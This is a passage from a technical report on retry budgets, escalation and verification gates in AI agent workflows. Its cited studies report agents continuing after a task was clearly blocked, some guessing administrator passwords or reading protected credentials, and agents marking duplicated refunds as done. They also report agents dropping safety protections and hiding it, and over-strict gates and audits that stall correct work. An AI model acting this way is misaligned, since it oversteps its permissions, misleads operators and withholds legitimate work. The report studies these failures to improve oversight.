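Conner and colleagues also tried a natural repair, a flag that stays on from the first activation until the capability completes, but it led to a different failure. A controller has to reach its goal only if the environment satisfies the assumption, and the environment can't signal completion for a capability that the controller never activates again. The controller could therefore meet its specification without reaching the goal, simply by not retrying. In one generated strategy for the delivery task, it could enter a loop in which it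 repeatedly activated the capability for placing an item and never retried the movement it still had to complete.

The simplest safeguard for an agent workflow is to count all failures on a task and never reset the count during a run. If the count resets after any success, the workflow can keep retrying indefinitely. For example, when an editor changes a file successfully before every failed test, a counter of consecutive failures never gets past one. A designer who wants a reset can tie it to evidence of progress, such as fewer failing tests than at any earlier point in the run.

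### Shared budgets

When many workflows draw on one budget, a burst of demand can leave nothing for later work. In Mohammadi's simulation, a price alert gives all fifty agents a reason to buy at the same time. The published settings imply about 125 proposed purchases during the alert's 50 ticks, compared with about 24 in the other 950 ticks of the budget period. The shared budget admitted all routine purchases before the alert and 14% of those the alert triggered. Once the budget was empty, later purchases could not go through until the next period, although the agents making them had done nothing wrong.

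Enlarging the budget reduces this starvation but weakens the guarantee. When the budget was twice the tolerable loss, up to 33% of runs exceeded the tolerable loss. Dividing the budget worked better. In a separate test, a well-behaved workflow running beside a misbehaving one achieved 48% of its throughput when they shared a single ledger, and 89% when each had its own ledger under the common limit. Mohammadi also tested a separate authority that could approve up to 50 extra purchases per period. This restored liveness after the burst to 93% but added $75,000 in approved exposure.

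The budget in this study measures potential losses, not retries, and all the results come from a simulation. The percentages therefore won't carry over to retry budgets, but the mechanism should. If a model provider fails for a minute, all the workflows that depend on it start retrying at once and may drain a shared pool before the provider recovers. With ten workflows and 100 retries, one compromise would be to reserve five retries for each workflow and share the other fifty. A burst could then exhaust the shared retries, but a workflow that had not yet retried would still have its five.

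A shared limit can also prevent the event that should end a failure. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a model in which the system must eventually reject an agent that has made four requests. Two agents share a ledger with room for six entries. If each makes three requests, the ledger is full and the system can't process another, so the required rejection never happens. This is Fernandez's explanation of why a check on a bounded model failed. The checking program ran out of memory before it could produce an example run, so the explanation isn't evidence about a deployed ledger.

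A shared retry budget can run out before any worker reaches the point where it must ask for help. Suppose two workers share six attempts, and each must ask for help after four failures. If both fail three times, they exhaust the budget before either asks. To guarantee that both can reach the threshold, the budget needs at least eight attempts, plus whatever the requests for help use.

### What coding agents do when a task is blocked

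Chen and colleagues measured how agents use their budget after seeing that a task is blocked. They studied single coding agents, so the results don't show how a planner or reviewer would respond, but any worker in a workflow could behave this way. The researchers took 102 repair tasks from ten Python repositories and introduced faults into the agents' environment. Six of the faults were persistent barriers that only outside help could remove, such as a read-only file system or source files the agent had no permission to change. Each run could last up to 80 steps.

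For each run with a persistent barrier, a program found the step at which the agent had enough evidence of the problem. If the source files belonged to the administrator, for example, the agent had enough evidence once it had been refused an edit and had either checked who owned the files or been refused a change to their permissions. The agents could stop honestly at any time by ending the task and marking the repair as unverified.

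They found the evidence quickly. Of 4,344 runs with a persistent barrier, 98.6% reached this point, on average after about 7.5 steps. The agents then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 33.5% of all these runs continued to the 80-step limit. Every run that hit the limit already had sufficient evidence, so a higher limit would have bought only more of the same. The averages hide large differences between models:

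| Model | Tool calls after sufficient evidence | Runs that reached the limit | Final report named the blocker and cited evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | 0.0% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | 0.0% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | 0.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | 0.6% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 40.5% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 48.8% | 26.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 90.4% | 4.2% |
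| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | 87.1% | 7.9% |

The last column is low for Haiku and Kimi mainly because a run that hits the limit ends without a final report. Their operators would learn that the budget had run out but not why. An orchestrator could avoid this by reserving the last few steps for a report. The scoring program also misses some correct reports because it looks for particular words.

Stopping early doesn't seem to depend on coding ability. The 30B Qwen model solved the smallest share of unblocked tasks (43.1%) but almost never reached the limit. Watching for repeated calls would not have caught every agent that continued too long. When the sandbox stopped working early in the run, 79.3% of Kimi's later calls were exact repeats, compared with 5.9% of Haiku's.

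Long runs also gave agents more time to break rules, so a generous retry budget may lead a stalled agent to commit a violation. In 3.8% of the runs with persistent barriers, an agent made at least one request that the researchers classed as unsafe, such as guessing an administrator's password or trying to read protected credentials. The figure for Gemini 3.5 Flash was 18.0%. In the paired comparison, none of these requests came before the agent had sufficient evidence.

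### When to retry, change method, escalate or stop

The researchers repeated the experiment after giving the agents a tool for asking a human for help, along with instructions on when to use it. Among pairs of runs where the agent found sufficient evidence both times, the share that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of calls after finding the evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The agents didn't find the evidence any sooner, so the improvement came from what they did with it. Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help in only 19.7% of its blocked runs, so offering the tool isn't always enough.

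Agents can also ask for help too early. In the condition where the sandbox failed twice and then recovered, ten of 816 runs with the tool ended in a request for help and an empty patch, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. In all ten, the first error came from the file editor. Terra and Kimi continued in 14 other runs that began with the same error, and all 14 produced a patch. The agent switched from the editor to shell commands in ten of these 14 runs, and five of the resulting patches passed the tests. It retried the editor in the other four, and three of those patches passed. Both methods can work, but these groups are too small to compare them.

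The choice depends on what the failure reveals:

| What the agent knows | What to do |
|---|---|
| The error may be transient, and a full attempt still fits the deadline | Retry after a delay |
| The same approach keeps failing, but another permitted one exists | Change method, and keep counting failures against the same task |
| Only somebody else can remove the obstacle | Escalate, even if attempts remain |
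| The agent can write the repair but not test it | Save the repair and report that it is unverified |
| The budget can't cover another useful attempt, or the reported bug doesn't exist | Stop and report why |

An agent that retries with a different method has to stay within its permissions. It may use the shell to edit a file if the editor has crashed, but it may not guess a password to get around a refused edit.

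Escalation also needs somebody to respond. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-Coder 30B on 102 tasks. When a request for help was accepted, a script removed the obstacle and let the agent continue. They added a monitor that detected patterns of evidence and reminded the agent to review what work was still possible. With the monitor, accepted requests rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs, and completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The success rate on unblocked tasks barely changed.

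The quality of the request affects how quickly the next person can act. As the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra rated 74.1% of the requests in the main experiment sufficient to act on. Nearly all of them described the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% didn't fully explain what the agent had already changed or tested. A request form with separate fields for finished work, unfinished work and test results would prompt the agent for that information.

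## Retrying when the outcome of the last attempt is unknown

Repeating a payment can lose money, rather than just the few minutes lost by repeating a failed test run. Suppose a customer-service agent orders an $80 refund and the payment service pays it, but the network loses the confirmation and the agent's request times out. If the agent sends the request again, the service may pay another $80, which violates the rule against paying the same refund twice. If the agent never sends it again, the refund may stall and stay open forever.

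The timeout doesn't show which action is right. The request may have failed, the service may still be working on it, or the service may already have paid. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score an agent's decision against all three situations. Their tasks come from software development, but the scoring carries over to the refund:

| What the agent does next | Request failed | Payment still in progress | Payment already made |
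|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original key | One refund, closed | One refund, closed | One refund, closed |
| Resend with a new key | One refund, closed | Two refunds | Two refunds |
| Wait, or report the outcome as unresolved | No refund, open | One refund, open | One refund, open |
| Report the refund as done | No refund, wrongly closed | One refund, closed | One refund, closed |

Counting duplicates alone would give a perfect score to an agent that always leaves the refund unresolved. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key for a safe retry and an invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", Luna made the safe retry in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it an unrelated string and "not a recommendation", Luna made the safe retry in only 22 of 40 and left the other 18 unresolved. It caused no duplicates under either wording,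 so a count of duplicates would have missed the difference. Two other GPT-5.6 models made the safe retry every time.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking a ticket as closed is idempotent, but paying $80 is not. An idempotency key is a label, such as `refund-order-1182`, that the agent attaches to a request so that the service can recognize a repeat. The service stores the key with the outcome, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored outcome instead of paying again.

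Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that keys solve the problem if the service acts on each key at most once. The agent resends the request with the same key until it gets a confirmation. Every copy of the request carries that key, including any still in progress, so the service pays the refund at most once. The agent stops only when it gets a confirmation, so the service also pays at least once, provided that a confirmation eventually gets through. If the service stays down, the agent will exhaust its retry budget with the refund still unresolved.

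The key also has to be on the first request and stay the same on every retry. Li tested language models on simulated services, including a version in which every operation that needed a key accepted one. When the original request was still in progress, agents resent it with the original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases they had left the key off the first request, and 68% of those retries caused duplicates. Twice an agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries caused duplicates. Software that creates one key per refund and attaches it to every attempt would prevent both mistakes.

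Keys also expire. Suppose the payment service stores them for 24 hours. The workflow crashes on Friday evening, just after the payment, and an operator restarts it on Monday. The workflow resends the request with the correct key, but the service has deleted its copy and pays another $80. Retrying with a key is therefore safe only if

$$\text{longest delay between first and last attempt} < \text{key lifetime}$$

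Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, points out that engineers rarely make this comparison because the delay depends on numbers in several places, including how often the system saves its state, how long it may stay down, and how long it takes to work through the backlog. In one test, Sharma killed a payment process after it had charged a customer and kept it down until a simulated provider had deleted the key. The restarted process sent the same order with the same key, and the provider charged the customer again. When the provider kept the key for longer, it made no second charge.

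In the faulty payment systems that Sharma generated, simulated five-minute outages exposed only 15% of these timing defects, and exposing all of them required 12-hour outages.

### Why an empty lookup proves little

If the service doesn't support keys, the agent may be able to look up whether it has paid. If it finds the refund, it can close the case. If it finds nothing, it still can't be sure the refund failed, because the list of payments may be out of date or the original request may still be in progress. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a lookup can correctly report the current number of payments while an older request is still on its way.

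Li proves that lookups alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose the list is out of date by at most $\lambda$, and the agent follows a policy that always completes the refund within time $T$ of the timeout if the original request failed. The only way to complete it is to resend the request, so the policy must do so by time $T$. Now suppose the original request didn't fail but is slow, and the service pays at time $\delta$ after the timeout, where

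$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

Every lookup before time $T$ comes back empty, just as it would if the request had failed. The agent therefore resends the request here too, and the customer gets two refunds. An agent that never resends avoids the double refund, but it stalls whenever the original request fails.

If the service guarantees that it will finish or drop every request within time $\Delta$, the agent can wait for $\Delta + \lambda$ before checking and treat an empty result as proof that nothing happened. In Li's simulations, when every slow request took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the right number of executions in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, and runs averaged about 50 simulated minutes. With keys available for every operation, agents succeeded in 92% of runs and took less than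 a minute.

Better models help only when a lookup can reveal whether the last attempt succeeded. When a service had acted but its confirmation was lost, six frontier models caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, the same habit led to duplicates in 56% of runs. Operations with no lookup had fewer duplicates (13%) than comparable operations with one (28% to 31%), because agents that couldn't check usually asked a human operator. The exact rates depend on the faults Li chose to simulate. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agents reported the task as completed.

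### What the two generals problem rules out

The refund case resembles the two generals problem. Two generals can defeat an enemy only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing that B received the message. B sends an acknowledgement but won't attack without knowing that it arrived, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

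Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, prove that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee a joint attack by two generals whose messages may be lost. Suppose $k$ delivered messages are too few but $k+1$ are enough. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender attacks whether or not it did. The other general must do the same, since the protocol never lets one attack alone. Then $k$ messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Since zero messages are too few, no number is enough.

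If messages can always get lost, any protocol that guarantees the generals never attack alone also guarantees that they never attack. Even a weaker guarantee, that if one general attacks the other will eventually attack, is impossible. The impossibility result does not rule out a protocol under which both very probably attack. It also differs from the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, where the network delivers every message but a process may crash.

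In the refund case, the service "attacks" by paying and the workflow "attacks" by recording the payment. No exchange of confirmations can guarantee that these two actions will eventually match, unless the service never pays. But a service that honours idempotency keys can guarantee that it pays at most once, and it will pay once if any request gets through. It doesn't have to wait for the workflow to learn of the payment, because the customer benefits from the money either way. No protocol can rule out a period in which the customer has the refund and the workflow has no proof of it. That period lasts until a later confirmation gets through, which may never happen if the connection doesn't recover.

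### Durable records and reservations

An agent that crashes may lose its memory of the request as well as the confirmation. A durable record on disk or in a database prevents this. The workflow records the refund and its key before it sends the request, then records the result when it arrives. After a crash, if there is no entry, the workflow never sent the request and can safely send it. If the entry has a result, the workflow doesn't need to send another request. If the entry has no result, the outcome is unknown, because the crash may have come before or after the payment.

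The workflow then has to reconcile its record with the service's, for example by a lookup. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this step by crashing an agent system after an action had taken effect but before the system had recorded it. The full system, which had durable records, keys and reconciliation, resolved all 100 cases. With reconciliation switched off, the keys still prevented duplicates, but all 100 outcomes remained unknown, leaving the workflows stalled. Xu wrote both the agent system and the target system, and the actions were simple ones such as updating a ticket, so the counts show how the mechanisms work but don't predict failure rates in practice.

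While the outcome is unknown, the workflow should also treat the $80 as possibly spent. Otherwise a second agent might see an unpaid refund and order it again under a new key. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a system that reserves the right to perform an action. The system keeps the reservation, even after a timeout, until it gets a receipt or authoritative proof that the action can no longer happen. But a reservation can last indefinitely if the service provides neither. The workflow then needs a person who can find out what happened, perhaps by asking the customer to check a bank statement.

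### Four policies for a refund

The agent may also lose its permission to issue refunds while the outcome is unknown. It then shouldn't order a new payment, but it may still need to record one that the service has already made. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) studied this with 336 scripted histories of a single refund, covering every combination of 14 sequences of events, three kinds of provider, four recovery policies and two host systems. One host was LangGraph and the other was Temporal, a platform that resumes interrupted workflows. One kind of provider recognizes repeated keys for a limited time, another answers lookups but ignores keys, and the third does neither.

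The policies differ in what they do after an interruption:

- Cached retry resends the request with a new key and relies on the old permission.
- Revalidation resends with a new key only if the agent still has permission, and otherwise leaves the outcome unresolved.
- Stable key resends with the original key.
- Ledger reconciliation looks for evidence of the earlier request and never resends it. If it finds no confirmation, it leaves the outcome unresolved and keeps the reservation.

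Each policy ran through 42 histories per host, and the results on the two hosts were identical:

| Policy | Passed | Completed | Correctly denied | Unresolved | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached retry | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| Revalidation | 36 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable key | 31 | 16 | 15 | 0 | 11 |
| Ledger reconciliation | 42 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 0 |

A history passes if the policy breaks none of the study's safety rules, whether or not the customer gets the refund. In 15 histories the agent had no valid permission for the refund from the start, for instance because it had expired or the payment details had changed, so refusing was correct. In six others, ledger reconciliation couldn't establish what had happened. Three involved a provider that offered neither keys nor lookups, and three involved a payment that was still pending. The policy made no false claim about these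 six, so they pass too. Its perfect score is therefore

$$21 + 15 + 6 = 42$$

Of the 27 refunds that the agent was allowed to make, the policy completed 21, or 78%.

Revalidation avoided six violations that occurred under cached retry, but it left those six cases unresolved and completed no more refunds than cached retry did. The stable-key policy made duplicate payments in nine histories because the provider didn't recognize keys or had deleted the one in use. It also resent the request without current permission in six histories, and at least four histories had both faults. Ledger reconciliation did better partly because the study let the agent look up an old payment after losing permission to make new ones. If the host or the application had saved the confirmation before the interruption, the policy could complete the refund even when the provider offered no lookups.

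These figures don't show how real agents behave, because no language model took part. Marla and Bhatnagar wrote the policies, the simulated provider and the program that checked the results. The two hosts unsurprisingly produced identical results, since both ran the same application logic. The choice of events also favours a policy that never resends, because it leaves out a request that gets lost on its way to the provider, where resending is the only way to pay the customer. Ledger reconciliation would stall in that case, while a stable key would complete the refund if the provider recognized the key.

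Agents can also make the opposite mistake and put completion ahead of safety. After a protective service such as a file scanner fails, an agent may finish the task with weaker protection, and the completed task then hides the violation. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this in 39 of the 50 runs where agents dropped a protection after a fault.

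## Strict evidence checks that stop correct work

A workflow can require evidence at a gate so that an agent can't finish a task by dropping a protection. Such a gate usually fails closed, meaning that it blocks progress whenever the evidence is missing or in doubt. If the bug-repair team's test service crashes and no test report arrives, the gate keeps even a correct patch out of the main branch.

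*Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a gate of this sort for software written by agents. It blocks a release if the evidence is missing, its signature is invalid, or a log doesn't match its recorded digest (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). On GitHub, a required check that reports "skipped" or "neutral" counts as satisfied, so the gate has to report a failure when it can't find the evidence.

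### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

A gate can accept invalid work or reject valid work. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, define a rate for each error:

$$\alpha = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{work is defective}), \qquad \beta = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{work is correct})$$

A gate that rejects everything has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, so $\alpha$ alone would make it look perfect.

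Attempts to lower $\alpha$ can easily raise $\beta$. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined a gate that was supposed to check repaired accounting records by testing whether debits equalled credits and whether every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both tests, so an agent could satisfy the gate by deleting the records. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate with a similar fault. One part of it reported no false positives because it had run neither of its two checks. Requiring a minimum amount of material to check fixes this, but Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that too high a minimum makes the gate reject legitimate work.

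It is also hard to know when $\alpha$ is low enough. After repairs, the gates in the catalogue accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results, but a new family of defects then got past them 23.3% of the time.

If work must pass a second gate as well as the first, the set of accepted work can't grow, so $\alpha$ can't rise and $\beta$ can't fall. This is true however poor the second gate is, and a designer who measures only $\alpha$ will miss any rise in $\beta$. *IACDM* (2026), which presents a method for AI-assisted software development, warns that making a gate harder to fool without fixing its false refusals "produces stuck agents rather than honest ones".

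### How small rejection rates add up

If correct work has to pass $n$ gates, and each wrongly rejects it with probability $\beta$, independently of the others, it passes all of them at the first attempt with probability

$$(1-\beta)^n$$

| False-rejection rate per gate | 3 gates | 5 gates | 10 gates | 20 gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.1% | 90.4% | 81.7% | 66.8% |
| 5% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
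| 10% | 72.9% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% |

An agent can often repair its submission and try again, but this uses up the budget. Suppose the bug-repair team's patch takes 12 minutes to write and must then pass five gates, each of which takes two minutes. A run without rejections takes 22 of the 30 minutes. If each rejection costs six minutes (four to repair the submission and two to check it again), the team can afford only one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of at most one rejection is

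$$0.9^5 + 5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.886$$

so correct work misses the deadline in about 11% of runs. With $\beta = 0.2$, it does so in 34%.

This calculation assumes that a gate may accept on the second attempt what it rejected on the first. But a gate may reject a patch for a fixed reason unrelated to whether the patch works. If the agent never discovers what the gate requires, a false-rejection rate of 10% per gate stops 41% of correct runs, and the repair attempts only waste time.

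### Gates written by language models

Fixed reasons appear to be common in gates that language models write. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks. For each task, the model had to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. The study then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden test cases, including valid solutions that took an unexpected route.

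Depending on the model, the programs accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. A crash on a valid solution counted as a failure to accept it, but for every model, most of these failures were explicit rejections.

Some checking programs reject every solution to their task, valid or not, so resubmitting the same work to them always fails. Such programs caused 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections in the records of nine models. In a separate batch of GPT-6 Astra's checking programs, about a third rejected everything.

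The reasons were often small oversights. One program checked an agent's handling of a credit-card request against a list of permitted tools. The list left out a harmless lookup of past disputes, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions. Another counted the office items in an order by searching for keywords, which didn't include headphones.

The models had tested their programs before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty programs to see why testing had missed the fault. For eight of them, the model had tried only solutions that the faulty condition allowed. For the other eight, the model submitted the program even though no intended solution had fully passed during testing. They chose these 16 to explain known failures, so the even split can't be used to estimate how common each mistake is. They recommend checking that at least one correct solution passes, then trying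 correct solutions that differ in permitted ways, such as by making the fix in a different file. They haven't measured how much these tests help.

### A patch's path through LoopSkill

LoopSkill, the coding workflow in which none of the 19 scored runs finished, has an unusually demanding gate called the State Gateway. It checks only whether everything submitted matches the official record, not whether a patch fixes the bug. Zhao and colleagues designed it to prevent mix-ups, such as a reviewer approving a different patch with the same filename.

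A patch has to go through five stages:

1. The controller asks the gateway to open a job for the worker. The request must match the current version of the record, the goal and the controller's lease, which is its temporary right to act. The job also fixes the worker's role and a digest of the instructions.
2. The controller sends the instructions and records which task received them. That task has to belong to the job the gateway opened.
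3. The worker edits the code. Software captures the complete patch, and the worker submits a report that must identify the job, the patch and any evidence files. The gateway accepts the result only if all of these match.
4. The reviewer gets a separate job and exactly the patch the gateway accepted. It can't edit the patch, and its report must identify both the review job and the worker's accepted result.
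5. To finalize the run, an outside process pauses the "heartbeat", an automation that keeps the workflow going, and confirms that it has stopped. The gateway checks that this is the registered heartbeat and that all required results and reviews are complete.

If anything fails to match, the gateway is supposed to leave the record unchanged. The third stage alone involves three kinds of digest, one for each evidence file, one for the whole patch and one for the report. If a worker supplies the wrong kind, the gateway rejects its submission even if the patch is good.

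### Fewer correct patches and no finished runs

Zhao and colleagues compared LoopSkill with two simpler arrangements on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from GitHub projects. Each arrangement had 30 minutes per task. A separate process then ran hidden tests on the patches. Two runs have no score because they were exposed to an earlier solution or private material.

| Arrangement | Correct patches | Share |
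|---|---|---|
| One coding agent | 14 of 20 | 70.0% |
| Coding agent and reviewer | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| Full LoopSkill protocol | 7 of 19 | 36.8% |

On the 18 tasks with scores for both LoopSkill and the reviewer arrangement, LoopSkill never succeeded where the other failed, while the opposite happened four times. This is weak evidence. If neither arrangement were better, all four differences would still point the same way with probability

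$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

The evidence for a difference from the single agent is somewhat stronger. All six differences favoured it, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

LoopSkill produced seven correct patches to the single agent's 14, perhaps because its protocol left less time for coding, and it failed to finalize any of the seven. The single agent also produced six wrong patches and had no independent review to help tell them from the correct ones. But LoopSkill's gateway couldn't have told them apart either, because it checks identities and leaves the reviewer to judge the code.

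### Where the 19 runs stopped

The researchers sorted the 19 unfinished runs into four groups, using the label with which each run ended:

| Group | Runs | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization and identity | 6 | The gateway rejected the set-up request (3) or a task identifier (1), or an identifier failed to arrive in time (2) |
| Patch and report | 8 | In most cases, the report didn't refer to the patch in the required form |
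| Transport and recovery | 3 | The workflow couldn't establish what had happened to a message before time ran out |
| Start-up and policy | 2 | A worker broke the start-up protocol (1), or an agent tried to open a forbidden private path (1) |

Six of the eight labels in the patch-and-report group concern the reference to the patch, and three record that the repair budget ran out. In several of these runs the patch existed, but the worker did not describe it as the gateway required. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the instructions and the software interface did not let a model build the correct request reliably, and that stricter wording would not have helped. In the transport group, LoopSkill did not resend messages that might already have arrived, which prevented duplicate work but left the run waiting.

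At least one of the 19 stops was correct, because the experiment's rules forbade access to the private path. The labels show where each run stopped but not necessarily why. The published counts also don't show which groups the seven correct patches belong to.

The study therefore can't show how much the stalls improved safety. It did not measure the false-acceptance rate or count the invalid submissions that reached the gateway. If there were many, some of the stalls may have been worthwhile, but if there were almost none, the protocol held up a lot of work and prevented almost nothing.

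The completion rate is also uncertain, because zero completions in 19 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. The researchers cut the trial short, from 140 planned runs to 60. The half-hour repairs also don't test the protocol on the long, interrupted projects it is meant for.

### Letting software fill in the identifiers

Zhao and colleagues propose keeping the checks but having software fill in every detail it can derive, including digests, file paths, version numbers, and job and role identifiers. The model would still interpret the bug report, write the patch and respond to the reviewer. If a response were lost, software would look for the task and direct the model to adopt it, resend it or stop.

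This is a sensible remedy because most of the failures involved details of this kind, and it could lower $\beta$ without weakening any check. But the researchers haven't tested the new design, and it may reveal further obstacles in later stages. Coordination software can also cause stalls, as Xia and colleagues' mediator did when tools failed unexpectedly.

The software needs to record the patch's digest when it hands the patch to the reviewer. If it instead filled in the digest of the current patch when the reviewer submitted a report, the digest would always match, even if the reviewer had read an older version.

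### Honest stalls in Goal-Autopilot

Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, argues that an unattended agent should stall rather than claim a success it hasn't verified, because people can recover from a stall, while a wrong result may be used before anyone checks it.

In Deng's system, Autopilot, a language model turns a goal into a series of steps, each with a check that a program can run. The system may report success only after every check on the path has passed, so a check that wrongly rejects a step can stall the workflow but can't cause a false success. A false success is still possible if the checks don't cover the whole goal, so an audit compares the plan with the wording of the goal before work begins.

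Deng compared Autopilot with StateFlow, which also divides work into steps but doesn't enforce the checks, and Reflexion, which has an agent reflect on its failures and try again. Each system attempted 20 small programming tasks with hidden traps and 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, five times with each of three models. This made 1,050 runs per system, each limited to ten minutes.

| System | Correct, reported as done | Wrong, reported as done | Correct, not reported as done | Stalled |
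|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 80 | 10 | 32 | 928 |
| Reflexion | 92 | 85 | 199 | 674 |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 | 6 | 488 |

The paper's table lists 85 successes for Autopilot, but with that figure Autopilot's four counts add up to 1,055 runs. Deng separately reports success rates of 26.67% on 300 trap runs and zero on 750 SWE-bench runs, which imply 80 successes in 1,050 runs.

In 866 of the 928 stalls, the audit blocked the plan before any agent had done any work. Another 43 runs ran out of time. The remaining 19 include worker errors, unreadable records, and three runs that were recorded as "done" but failed the hidden test. Those three look more like false completions than stalls, and counting them that way would raise Autopilot's total of false completions from 10 to 13.

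Many of the blocked tasks were feasible. StateFlow completed 293 runs with the same models and time limit, including at least 213 that Autopilot didn't complete. The audit was sometimes too literal. In an earlier trial of 35 runs, it blocked 14, and Deng reports that seven of those would have produced correct work. One goal listed several kinds of unsafe file path that the program had to reject, and the audit tended to block plans that didn't mention all of them, even when the finished code would have handled them.

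In return, Autopilot's claims became much more reliable. About 89% of its reported completions were correct, compared with 53% for StateFlow and 52% for Reflexion. Whether this is worth the lost work depends on the harm from a false completion. If a correct completion is worth 1, a false one costs $c$, and any other outcome counts as 0, Autopilot does better than StateFlow when

$$80 - 10c > 293 - 263c, \quad \text{that is, when } c > \frac{213}{253} \approx 0.84$$

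Autopilot is therefore better if a false completion does about as much harm as a correct one does good. But once $c$ exceeds 8, Autopilot scores below 0, which is what a system that refuses every task would score. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend on stalled tasks.

Nearly all of Autopilot's advantage in honesty came from SWE-bench Lite, where it made 5 false claims and StateFlow made 253. Autopilot completed none of its 750 runs there, so a system that refused every run would have done slightly better. On the trap tasks, where Autopilot did complete some work, its rate of false completions was 1.67% against StateFlow's 3.33%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment shows that the audit and the enforced checks together prevent false claims, but it provides little evidence that they can do so while letting most correct work through. The stalls also weren't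 especially recoverable, since 866 of them left only a rejected plan to resume from.

### Measuring how often a gate blocks safe actions

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured wrongful blocks directly by pairing dangerous cases with harmless ones that look similar. In each case, data changes after an agent has read it but before the agent acts. In one pair, the agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation when either the validation result changes to "failed", which makes the action unsafe, or an audit field changes, which doesn't matter. Both changes raise the record's version number from 17 to 18.

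The researchers built such cases for 16 infrastructure operations and ran them on a PostgreSQL database with three kinds of guard:

- A global guard blocks the action if anything in the tracked state has changed.
- A version guard blocks it if the record the agent read has a new version number.
- A condition guard checks whether the specific conditions for the action still hold.

A benign block here means that a guard stopped an action that would have completed safely without it. The benign-block rates below cover the 1,600 cases with harmless changes. The rates for unsafe writes and safe completions cover all 3,520 cases, including many where the guard should block the action.

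| Guard | Benign-block rate | Unsafe writes | Safe completions | Unlisted hazards let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% | Not reported |
| Global | 100% | 0% | 29.0% | 2 of 5 |
| Version | 80% | 0% | 38.1% | 2 of 5 |
| Condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 5 of 5 |

The extra blocks by the other two guards added no safety against the hazards that the condition guard's rules covered. The last column shows the results for five hazards that the researchers added and the rules didn't mention, such as an approval that expired after the agent read it. The condition guard let all five through, while the global and version guards stopped three of them. A strict guard can therefore protect against some conditions that its designer forgot to list.

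The version guard blocks more correct work when harmless changes are more common. In a separate test with 16 other programs writing to the database, the share of all attempts it blocked because of harmless changes rose from 4.8% to 45.5% as the share of harmless writers grew from 10% to 70%.

The digest check in the bug-repair workflow resembles a version guard, since it rejects the reviewer's report after any change to the patch, even a tidied comment. A condition guard would have to detect whether the edit affects anything the reviewer approved. That is much harder than checking a few database fields, so a strict digest check may still be the better choice for code. The team could reduce these rejections by stopping edits during review, or shorten repeat reviews by asking the reviewer to read only what has changed.

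The experiment also supports Zhao and colleagues' idea of letting software fill in identifiers. When the version guard used the version number a model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Models sometimes wrote a number other than the one they had seen, and it happened to match the new version. When software recorded the number at the time of reading, no unsafe writes occurred, and safe completions rose from 37.8% to 41.7%.

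Explaining clearly why an action was blocked can reduce retries. Zheng and colleagues tested this on cases where a change had made the action unsafe. When the notice reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, agents retried the action after 48.2% of blocks. When it identified the failed condition and gave the current value, they retried after 1.6%.

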